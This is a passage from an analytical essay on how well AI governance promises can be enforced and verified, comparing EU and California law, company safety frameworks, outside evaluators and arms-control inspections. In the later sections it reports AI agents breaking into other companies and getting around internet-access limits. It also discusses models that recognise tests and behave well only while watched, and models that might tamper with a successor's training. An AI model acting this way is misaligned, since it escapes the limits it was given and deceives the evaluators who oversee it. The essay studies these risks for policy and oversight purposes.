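| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
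| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Do not deceive consumers | Already in force | Usually none for a first deception, then over $50,000 per violation of an order |

The differences in penalties are large enough to change a company's decision. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual sales could earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests in its framework. A single $1 million fine would not deter it, even if detection were certain. The European maximum would be $600 million, so a one-in-twelve chance of paying it would cancel the gain. This is the condition pL ≥ 1 again, with money in place of points. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a lawsuit has costs beyond the fine, but the American penalties still look small beside the revenue at stake. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the market, which would matter more to many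 companies than a fine.

Another weakness of SB 53 is that it lets companies set the thresholds their frameworks must describe. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore punishes a company for secretly breaking its promise but lets it weaken the promise openly. Worse, it can make a specific promise legally riskier than a vague one, because a company that promises to pause at a defined capability can violate its framework by carrying on, whereas a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is hard to violate.

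Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the framework that California's SB 53 requires them to publish and follow. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for the law in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. SB 53's ban on misleading statements may still apply to the voluntary policy, since the ban covers what a company says about managing catastrophic risk, but the duty to comply applies only to the required framework. The law therefore probably did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause in February 2026.

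### The federal bills

A federal law could be stronger than these state laws or could replace them with something weaker. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with 11 bipartisan co-sponsors that would require independent audits and incident reports. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could do this even if the company disagreed, whereas the Seoul commitments let the company decide when a risk is intolerable.

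As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new requirements for transparency, audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, proposed on 19 November to make the federal rules a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. An executive order of December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

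Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Otherwise they need President Trump's agreement, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

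### A regulator above the company

SB 53 applies to large frontier developers whether or not they have signed anything. Hindustan Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive attended the signing of the White House Accord but did not sign. Microsoft is free to ignore the accord, but it must obey any state law that covers it. Voluntary restraint is so difficult because companies worry that their competitors won't show the same restraint, and a legislature can remove that worry by binding every competitor in its jurisdiction on the same day.

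No body has comparable authority over the great powers, whose military AI matters most. The United States, China and Russia can each veto UN Security Council action against themselves. The International Court of Justice needs a state's consent to hear a case against it, and none of the three has given general consent. Smaller states are easier to compel, since they can face sanctions or lose an ally's protection.

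Domestic law does not close this gap. Congress can bind the Pentagon, but it is part of the state that made the promise, and it can repeal the rule if Americans come to believe that requiring human approval will make them lose a war. A company cannot repeal SB 53, though it can lobby against the law or reduce its business in California.

The advantage has limits. A Chinese developer that does no business in California or Europe can ignore both laws, because it is outside the regulators' authority. Governments may also want their own companies to win, and those that fear a foreign rival can weaken the rules at home. A company's legal duty to hold back therefore depends partly on whether its government is willing to hold back too. This is a reason for states to make agreements with each other, even when the immediate aim is to restrain companies.

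### Civilian models in military service

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if they began as civilian products. If a company trains a general-purpose model for office work and a defence ministry then uses it to rank targets, the Act does not cover the ministry's targeting system, but the company keeps its duties for the model it sells to ordinary European customers.

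SB 53 makes two exceptions for the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a company's framework required a filter that blocked help with weapons, and a Pentagon contract required the company to remove the filter, the contract would probably prevail. The Act would still cover other risks from the same model.

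Company frameworks mostly concern disasters such as a biological attack, not a lawful air strike that hits the wrong house. The Political Declaration covers targeting software, but it may not fill this gap because it lets each endorsing state decide what care is appropriate. A military can therefore use a civilian model with no rule in either set of promises about who must approve its recommendations.

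A contract between a company and the military can score high on all three parts of the test, because it is legally binding, can be very specific, and usually has a court or tribunal to settle disputes. A company could use one to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, but only if the military agrees. When Anthropic insisted on that limit, the Pentagon turned to companies that had accepted its terms.

### Can reputation and reciprocity replace law?

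One objection is that this comparison overstates the importance of law. States keep many promises that no court enforces, because they want others to trust them next time or fear that others will retaliate. Abbott and colleagues accept the point and list reciprocity and reputation among the many reasons for complying with rules. Even binding arms control treaties depend on reciprocity and reputation. Most such treaties allow a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and no outsider reviews that decision. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002.

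But it had to give six months' notice and a public reason, which gave Russia time to respond. A state can abandon the Political Declaration immediately and without telling anyone. Making a promise legally binding therefore adds limited protection, but it does give other states some warning.

Reputation is also a weak substitute because, if Lipson is right, governments choose informal agreements partly to put less of their reputation at risk. A state would probably lose less by ignoring a text it had deliberately kept non-binding than by breaking a treaty, though it would still lose something, since the text is public and allies can complain.

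Reciprocity works better when each side can respond to a breach by dropping its own restraint. If the United States handed nuclear launch decisions to software, China could do the same, and both would be in more danger. The Political Declaration lacks this deterrent because most of the states that endorsed it are friends of the United States, and the main US rivals stayed out. If the Pentagon removed human approval from a weapon, an ally such as Denmark would not retaliate by removing human approval from its own weapons. An ally could refuse to let the weapon operate from its territory, which might hurt the Pentagon more than a complaint would, but the declaration does not call for such a refusal.

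Companies face these informal pressures too. Customers can leave, staff can resign, and rivals can respond to a dropped safeguard by dropping one of their own. A fine adds to these pressures and does not depend on a competitor's willingness to retaliate.

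## Whether anyone could see a breach

California can fine a company for ignoring its own safety framework, and a state can retaliate when a rival breaks its word, but only if someone discovers the breach. In the condition pL ≥ 1, the law can raise L, but p, the chance of detection, is low for most of these promises.

### What an outsider would have to observe

Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can count a missile's warheads up close. Whether a human approves a strike depends on a setting in the targeting software, the procedure officers follow, and how long they have to decide. An army could change all three in an afternoon without changing how its drones look.

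Time pressure is especially hard to see. Suppose an army strikes 600 targets a day, and ten officers, each working a 12-hour shift, approve them. Each target gets 12 minutes of an officer's time. If the army cuts the ten officers to one, each target gets 72 seconds. A person still approves every strike, and an outsider who counts the strikes sees no change.

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What they would need to see |
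|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration: testing, training, senior oversight | Published policies | Test records, training records and orders, plus the state's own idea of "appropriate" |
| Pathways to Action: audit trails, incident reports | Whether a government has named a responsible official | The logs and reports themselves |
| Biden–Xi statement: human control over nuclear use | Almost nothing before a launch | Launch procedures, command software and any orders delegating authority |
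| Seoul commitments: publish a safety framework | The framework | Nothing more |
| Seoul commitments: hold back a model that is too dangerous | Which models the company has released | Unreleased models, test results and the company's reasoning about the remaining risk |
| White House Accord: controls, auditor, board committee | Whatever the company announces | The auditor's findings and what the board did about them |

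Only the promise to publish a framework is easy to check, and it is also one of the easiest to keep. The US–China incident channel does little to reveal breaches, because it carries only what the government responsible for an incident chooses to report.

### Why a state might refuse inspectors even if it is honest

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in. But they argue that inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles sees where the guards stand and which aircraft are out of repair.

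Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state keeps the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches it. G is the gain from having the new weapons, k is the cost of trying, and S is the benefit of the deal. A cheater loses S if caught, and also if the arming succeeds, because the new weapons then become known and the deal ends. With λ = 0.2, G = 10, k = 0.5 and S = 2, the transparency requirement, which is the minimum value of τ, is 0.69.

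Monitoring also has a maximum level, above which it reveals so much that the monitoring state does better by using what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. Coe and Vaynman call this maximum the security requirement. If it is 0.8 in the example, any level of monitoring between 0.69 and 0.8 will support a deal. If it is 0.6, no level will, even though both states would be better off with a deal than without one.

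In the model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing useful for war, however tempting it is to cheat. The obstacle is therefore the military information that inspections reveal, rather than distrust alone, and drafters can try to limit that information.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspecting shipyards.

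The arms races in the three sets of cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused, and governments had other reasons to keep building. But officials in these cases worried about this same problem in very different periods.

### Why some technologies are harder to limit

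The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector is likely to see other secrets too.

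| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: the best prospects for limits | Warships: states can rely on their own intelligence and avoid inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: needs intrusive inspections, but states can tolerate them | Cyber weapons, modern drones, biotechnology, space systems: the "dead zone" |

Attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons, which failed after three rounds of negotiation, show how the dead zone works. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so in the late 1970s the Soviet Union wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States refused, but it struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban would create an "unacceptable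 risk" by disclosing too much.

A technology can also move between categories. In the early 1960s Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers broke down over inspections. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, which the space rockets did not use. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

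Vaynman and Volpe hold politics and other influences constant, and they do not claim that technology decides the outcome. The pattern in the dead zone rests on only five cases, and some of the failures among them may have had other causes.

### Where military AI and company models fall

Most military AI probably belongs in the dead zone. Integration is high, since the Political Declaration's definition of AI covers payroll software as well as weapons. Distinguishability is low, because the same drone can film a harvest or choose a target, and a software update can switch it between the two within minutes. Inspectors who examined a targeting system would also learn what its sensors can detect, and perhaps which camouflage defeats it.

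Inspections that proved human control over nuclear launches would almost certainly be more intrusive than states would accept, although the launch decision looks more promising for verification because it is a single, isolated function. The relevant secrets include who can order a launch, how the order reaches the missiles and where an enemy could interrupt it. A state that revealed them might invite the attack its weapons are meant to deter.

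An inspector also has to test company models to tell a dangerous one from a harmless one, because both are large files of numbers on similar servers. The secrets stored alongside them are mostly commercial, such as a model's design and training methods.

Companies are easier to inspect than states, because a company can admit an inspector who is not a competitor and can sue one who leaks. States rarely have such an inspector, though the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear plants, comes close. In 1967, West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. It accepted inspections anyway, partly because they would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

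Outside inspectors create a security risk because attackers can steal from them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later searched METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but an evaluator with access to several companies' secrets would be an attractive target.

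### What a sample of inspections can find

Inspectors don't have to check everything. Suppose a state has 100 weapon systems, 5 of them operate without the human approval it promised, and inspectors pick 20 at random. They miss all five violations only if all five are among the 80 systems they leave alone. The chance of that is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

so the inspectors find at least one violation about 68 per cent of the time. Examining 45 systems raises the figure to 95 per cent. If only one system violates the rule, a sample of 20 finds it just 20 per cent of the time, so sampling is much better at catching a widespread practice than a single exception.

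The calculation assumes that a system in violation stays in violation until the inspectors arrive. This is reasonable for a banned missile, because moving or dismantling it takes time and may itself be visible, but a software setting can be changed back before the visit. If the state has a day's notice and restores the approval step in all five systems, the chance of detection falls from 68 per cent to zero. Inspecting all 100 systems would not help, because every one would comply during the visit.

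A careless state might not always bring its systems back into compliance before an inspection. If each of the five systems has a 10 per cent chance of still being in violation when the inspectors arrive, they find one about 10 per cent of the time. Surprise visits would help, but a military base can delay visitors at the gate for longer than it takes to change a setting. Inspectors would need a record of how the system ran between visits, and some reason to believe nobody had edited it.

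### New START and the Biological Weapons Convention

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited weapons that inspectors could count. Each side could deploy no more than 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers to carry them. They exchanged data on where those weapons were, and each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. An inspector could pick a missile from the declared list and check whether it carried the declared number of warheads.

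New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

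By October there was no replacement. Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and complained that it had received no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reported that the two countries had no treaty, no informal understanding and no talks on a new treaty, and that the United States would consider limits only if China took part. The dialogue on nuclear risks that the three presidents promised in Shenzhen does not give any country the right to inspect another's missiles.

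Good verification did not save New START. It let each side see what the other had, but only while both were willing to take part, and inspections ended almost six years before the limits did. That sequence is some comfort to anyone drafting a similar agreement, because a state that shuts out inspectors gives its rival a warning.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a very large secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. Member states later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect its biodefence work and its companies' secrets. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as the only arms control agreement in the dead zone, which includes biotechnology, and consider it flawed because of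 its verification problems.

The convention is a better guide than New START to what a treaty on human control would look like. Much of the equipment for making a vaccine can also make a weapon, much as one targeting system can run with or without human approval. Such a treaty can still establish that a practice is unacceptable, and it gives defectors something to denounce. It can't tell a worried government whether its rival is complying. (The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, which shows that a technology with civilian uses need not rule them out.)

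### What outside evaluators can check

Companies have no treaty inspectors, but they let outside organisations, called external evaluators, test their models or check their safeguards. In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator gets access to a finished model shortly before release and tries to make it do something dangerous.

Such tests are better at proving that a danger exists than at ruling one out. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent, it has that capability and the filter has failed, but if it doesn't, the evaluator may have prompted it poorly. OpenAI points out that results also depend on the "harness", the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and lets it recover from mistakes. A model that fails a hacking test with one harness may pass with a better one.

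Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers, describes three other limits in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

- A company may use a model internally long before release, and some of the worst failures could happen then. A model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model it runs, and nobody can learn that by questioning the model.
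- The model may recognise that it is being tested.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it gains if companies accept the argument, but the timing supports its point. An evaluator who arrives just before release cannot see what happened months earlier unless the company hands over the records.

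Companies have also controlled what evaluators could say. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI said that outsiders who tested a model before release needed the company's approval to publish the details. OpenAI also had the final say on what appeared in its system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models. Outsiders who tested a model after release could publish freely, but by then the public was already using it.

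### The 2026 pledges to let evaluators in

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies have since started embedding evaluators, on different terms.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company hardware and office space; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
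| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months; restrictions on whom they may talk to |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | On site for six weeks |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
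| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training, for debugging and alignment | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may question them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see that information and give the public their conclusions.

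The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested the arrangement by examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

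This is a commercial version of the trade-off between transparency and security. Anthropic may well have been right that a rival could use the details, and METR did see them, which gives readers more than a company press release would. But readers have to trust METR's account, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's terms have drawn more criticism. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees often know where to look for problems, but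 under this rule an employee who wanted to report one would reasonably hesitate.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors still have considerable access. Depending on what each evaluation needs, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but finds the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI described it as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, which are less demanding than that promise.

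Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This term is modest, but it may be the most useful one to copy, because an outsider can't judge a report of no problems without knowing what the evaluator wasn't allowed to examine.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A company can therefore avoid a strict one, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. The White House Accord also lets its signatories choose their own evaluators.

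Evaluators are funded in different ways. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator and was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably keep operating if a company it criticised cut off its access.

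Accenture's independence is harder to defend. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but a damaging report could still hurt their joint business. Regulators reduce a similar conflict in financial auditing by restricting what else an auditor may sell to a client, but no comparable rule covers AI evaluators under these pledges.

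### When the model recognises the test

Even an independent evaluator with full access may face a model that can tell it is being tested, perhaps because the task looks artificial or the email addresses are obviously fake. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI has found that it affects how models behave.

If a model does something dangerous in 1 per cent of real tasks, an evaluator running 300 realistic tests has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and behaves well in those, only 30 tests can reveal the behaviour, and the chance falls to 26 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the chance is zero, however many tests the evaluator runs. The weapon setting poses the same problem, except that here the company may be acting honestly and may be as deceived as the evaluator.

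Records of real use show evaluators what a model did when it had less reason to suspect a test. Apollo plans to look for attempts at subversion during OpenAI's internal use of its models and to check whether the models' reasoning would reveal them. Those records exist only inside the company, which is a strong argument for embedding evaluators there. They do not fully solve the problem, because a model may also notice that someone is monitoring its ordinary work.

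### Could outsiders verify rules on AI training?

Large training runs are easier to see than the behaviour of the models they produce. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run. At that rate, a run at SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. That many chips need a very large building, industrial cooling and tens of megawatts of electricity. A rule on training could therefore use something close to the counting that worked for missiles.

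Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and they are far from equally ready.

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are | Usable now, but silent on what the chips are computing |
| Sales and customs records | Who owns the chips | Partly usable; smuggling and resale leave gaps |
| Location checks | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner says | Technically feasible, but the chip has to answer honestly |
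| Training records | Whether a declared run followed the rules | Mostly research; unproven against a determined state |
| Chips that enforce limits themselves | Whether a forbidden run can start at all | Not ready, and no help with most chips already sold |

Location checks use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. If the reply comes back within a thousandth of a second, the chip can be no more than 150 kilometres from the server. An owner who extracted the key could fake the answer from another machine.

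Training records could reveal a breach that someone switches off before an inspector visits. During training, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone altered them. Later the inspector repeats the computation for some segments of the run and checks the results. If a developer has falsified 5 segments out of 100 and the inspector repeats 20, the chance of catching at least one is again 68 per cent, and this time the developer can't repair the record after learning of the inspection.

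But the inspector needs the training data and code to repeat a segment, and those are among a company's most valuable secrets. The same computation also gives slightly different results on different machines, so the inspector has to tell harmless differences from tampering. And a developer that runs a secret project on undeclared chips produces no record to check. Inspectors would therefore need a reliable count of chips as well as training records, and nobody outside the supply chain has such a count.

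A limit on computing power may also lose its value over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, and a company can improve an existing model without another large training run. Inspectors could perfectly verify compliance with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and still miss a dangerous model trained with a tenth of that.

None of these methods would reveal whether a person approves a strike, because they cover how developers build a model, not what an army does with it. Military systems can also be small. On the same assumptions, training a targeting model with 10²² operations would take about 29 chips running for ten days, and those chips would fit in a few cabinets on any base. An army that buys a finished civilian model would not need to train one.

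The methods could cover the largest general-purpose models, including ones that armed forces later use, if the models were trained in declared civilian data centres. A government that moved training to a classified site would again face the choice Coe and Vaynman describe between admitting foreign inspectors to a building full of other military secrets and asking its rival to trust it.

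## How the promises have held under pressure

Outsiders know much more about how well AI companies have kept their promises than about how well armed forces have. Companies publish safety reports, researchers score them, and journalists write about the lapses. The Political Declaration asks endorsing states to release only "appropriate information" about what they have done, and armed forces keep most of the rest secret. The Intercept had to sue for the contract records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which describes how closely OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI work with the US military.

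Many more corporate failures are known than military ones, partly because more people have been able to check on companies, so the difference is not evidence that states behave better.

### How companies have scored

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

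*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24, while Apple got only 4. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies 41 per cent.

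Companies did best where a promise suited their business. All 16 had published what their models could do, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let a federal institute test their models. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. (The results section gives 22.9 per cent, but with eleven zeros and no other score above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 21.) The highest average, 92 per cent for watermarking, is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically.

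A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that they found a breach. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves. Some scores may also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

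The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories to future commitments publish a report after six months, partly to show whether they changed anything.

### Late frameworks and disputed reports

The Seoul commitments are easier to test because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded that companies had fallen short. But its announcement, in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted 12 companies with published frameworks, out of 20 signatories.

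At least two of the others, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu AI), still train advanced models. Neither had published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They were then 16 months late with the easiest promise in the text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's response that the index's grading penalises open models, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about its grade, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published a framework.

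xAI technically published something on time. In February 2025 it posted a draft that applied only to unspecified future models, and it promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published the framework in August. It now appears in METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which is a reminder that a later count of published frameworks can hide how late some of them were.

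The dispute over Google was about what counts as a release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, describing that version as experimental, but did not publish a model card, its safety summary for the model, until about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. The Seoul text requires companies to be open about their safety work but sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model. Google could therefore deny a breach even though people were using the model before they could read about its risks.

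On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI called the suit unfair.

### Four companies retreat from the pledge to pause

Dropping the promise to stop does far more damage than publishing a document late. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

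The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments it made in earlier versions of its framework.

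Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Choosing between a C+ and a B takes judgment, so a more sympathetic panel might have given higher grades. The finding about pauses depends less on the graders, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy.

Anthropic's change in February 2026 drew the most criticism. The company blamed competitors who would not pause, unclear test results, and slow government action. One reviewer called the change a retreat that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the index recommends that Anthropic reverse it. The criticism blames Anthropic too much for the wider trend, since OpenAI had already added its clause about competitors in April 2025. But Anthropic's old pledge was especially important because the company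 had presented itself as willing to stop alone.

A conditional promise may be more honest than an unconditional one that the company would drop when it became hard to keep. But a pledge to pause is most useful when a rival is going ahead, which is when the new version lets Anthropic continue.

In mid-2026, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. None of them offered to pause first. According to the Future of Life Institute, each wanted several leading companies, in several countries including the United States and China, to stop together on terms that others could verify.

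### What made companies hold back

In the second half of 2026, two companies held back although no other company had agreed to. The background was a series of break-ins by AI models, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | What its models did | Discovery or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier |
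| 30 July | Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| 5 August | Meta | Broke into another company | Meta blamed a badly configured test by an outside firm |
| 18 September | Google | Broke into three companies in May | Google disclosed it after the Wall Street Journal asked |

OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks in August. It paused more work in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

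OpenAI's pledges, the incidents or outside pressure could have caused this restraint. The timing fits the incidents best, because each pause followed an agent's misbehaviour. OpenAI also talked about what the model had done. If the pledges had been decisive, it would probably have pointed instead to a threshold that its framework required it to respect. The framework may still have helped indirectly by giving worried employees a company document to cite, but outsiders can't measure that.

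Outside pressure seems to explain the disclosures better than the pauses. OpenAI could hardly have hidden a break-in that the victim had already noticed, and Google said nothing publicly for about four months, until a newspaper asked. California's lawsuit came too late to have caused the pauses, though OpenAI may have expected legal trouble.

The incidents also made continuing less attractive. A model that attacks strangers on the internet can expose its developer to lawsuits and drive away customers. In the earlier table, the payoff for cutting alone falls from 4 towards 2, so a company may restrain itself without any promise. That restraint could be temporary. If OpenAI's engineers stop the break-ins, the payoff for moving fast rises again, even if less visible problems remain.

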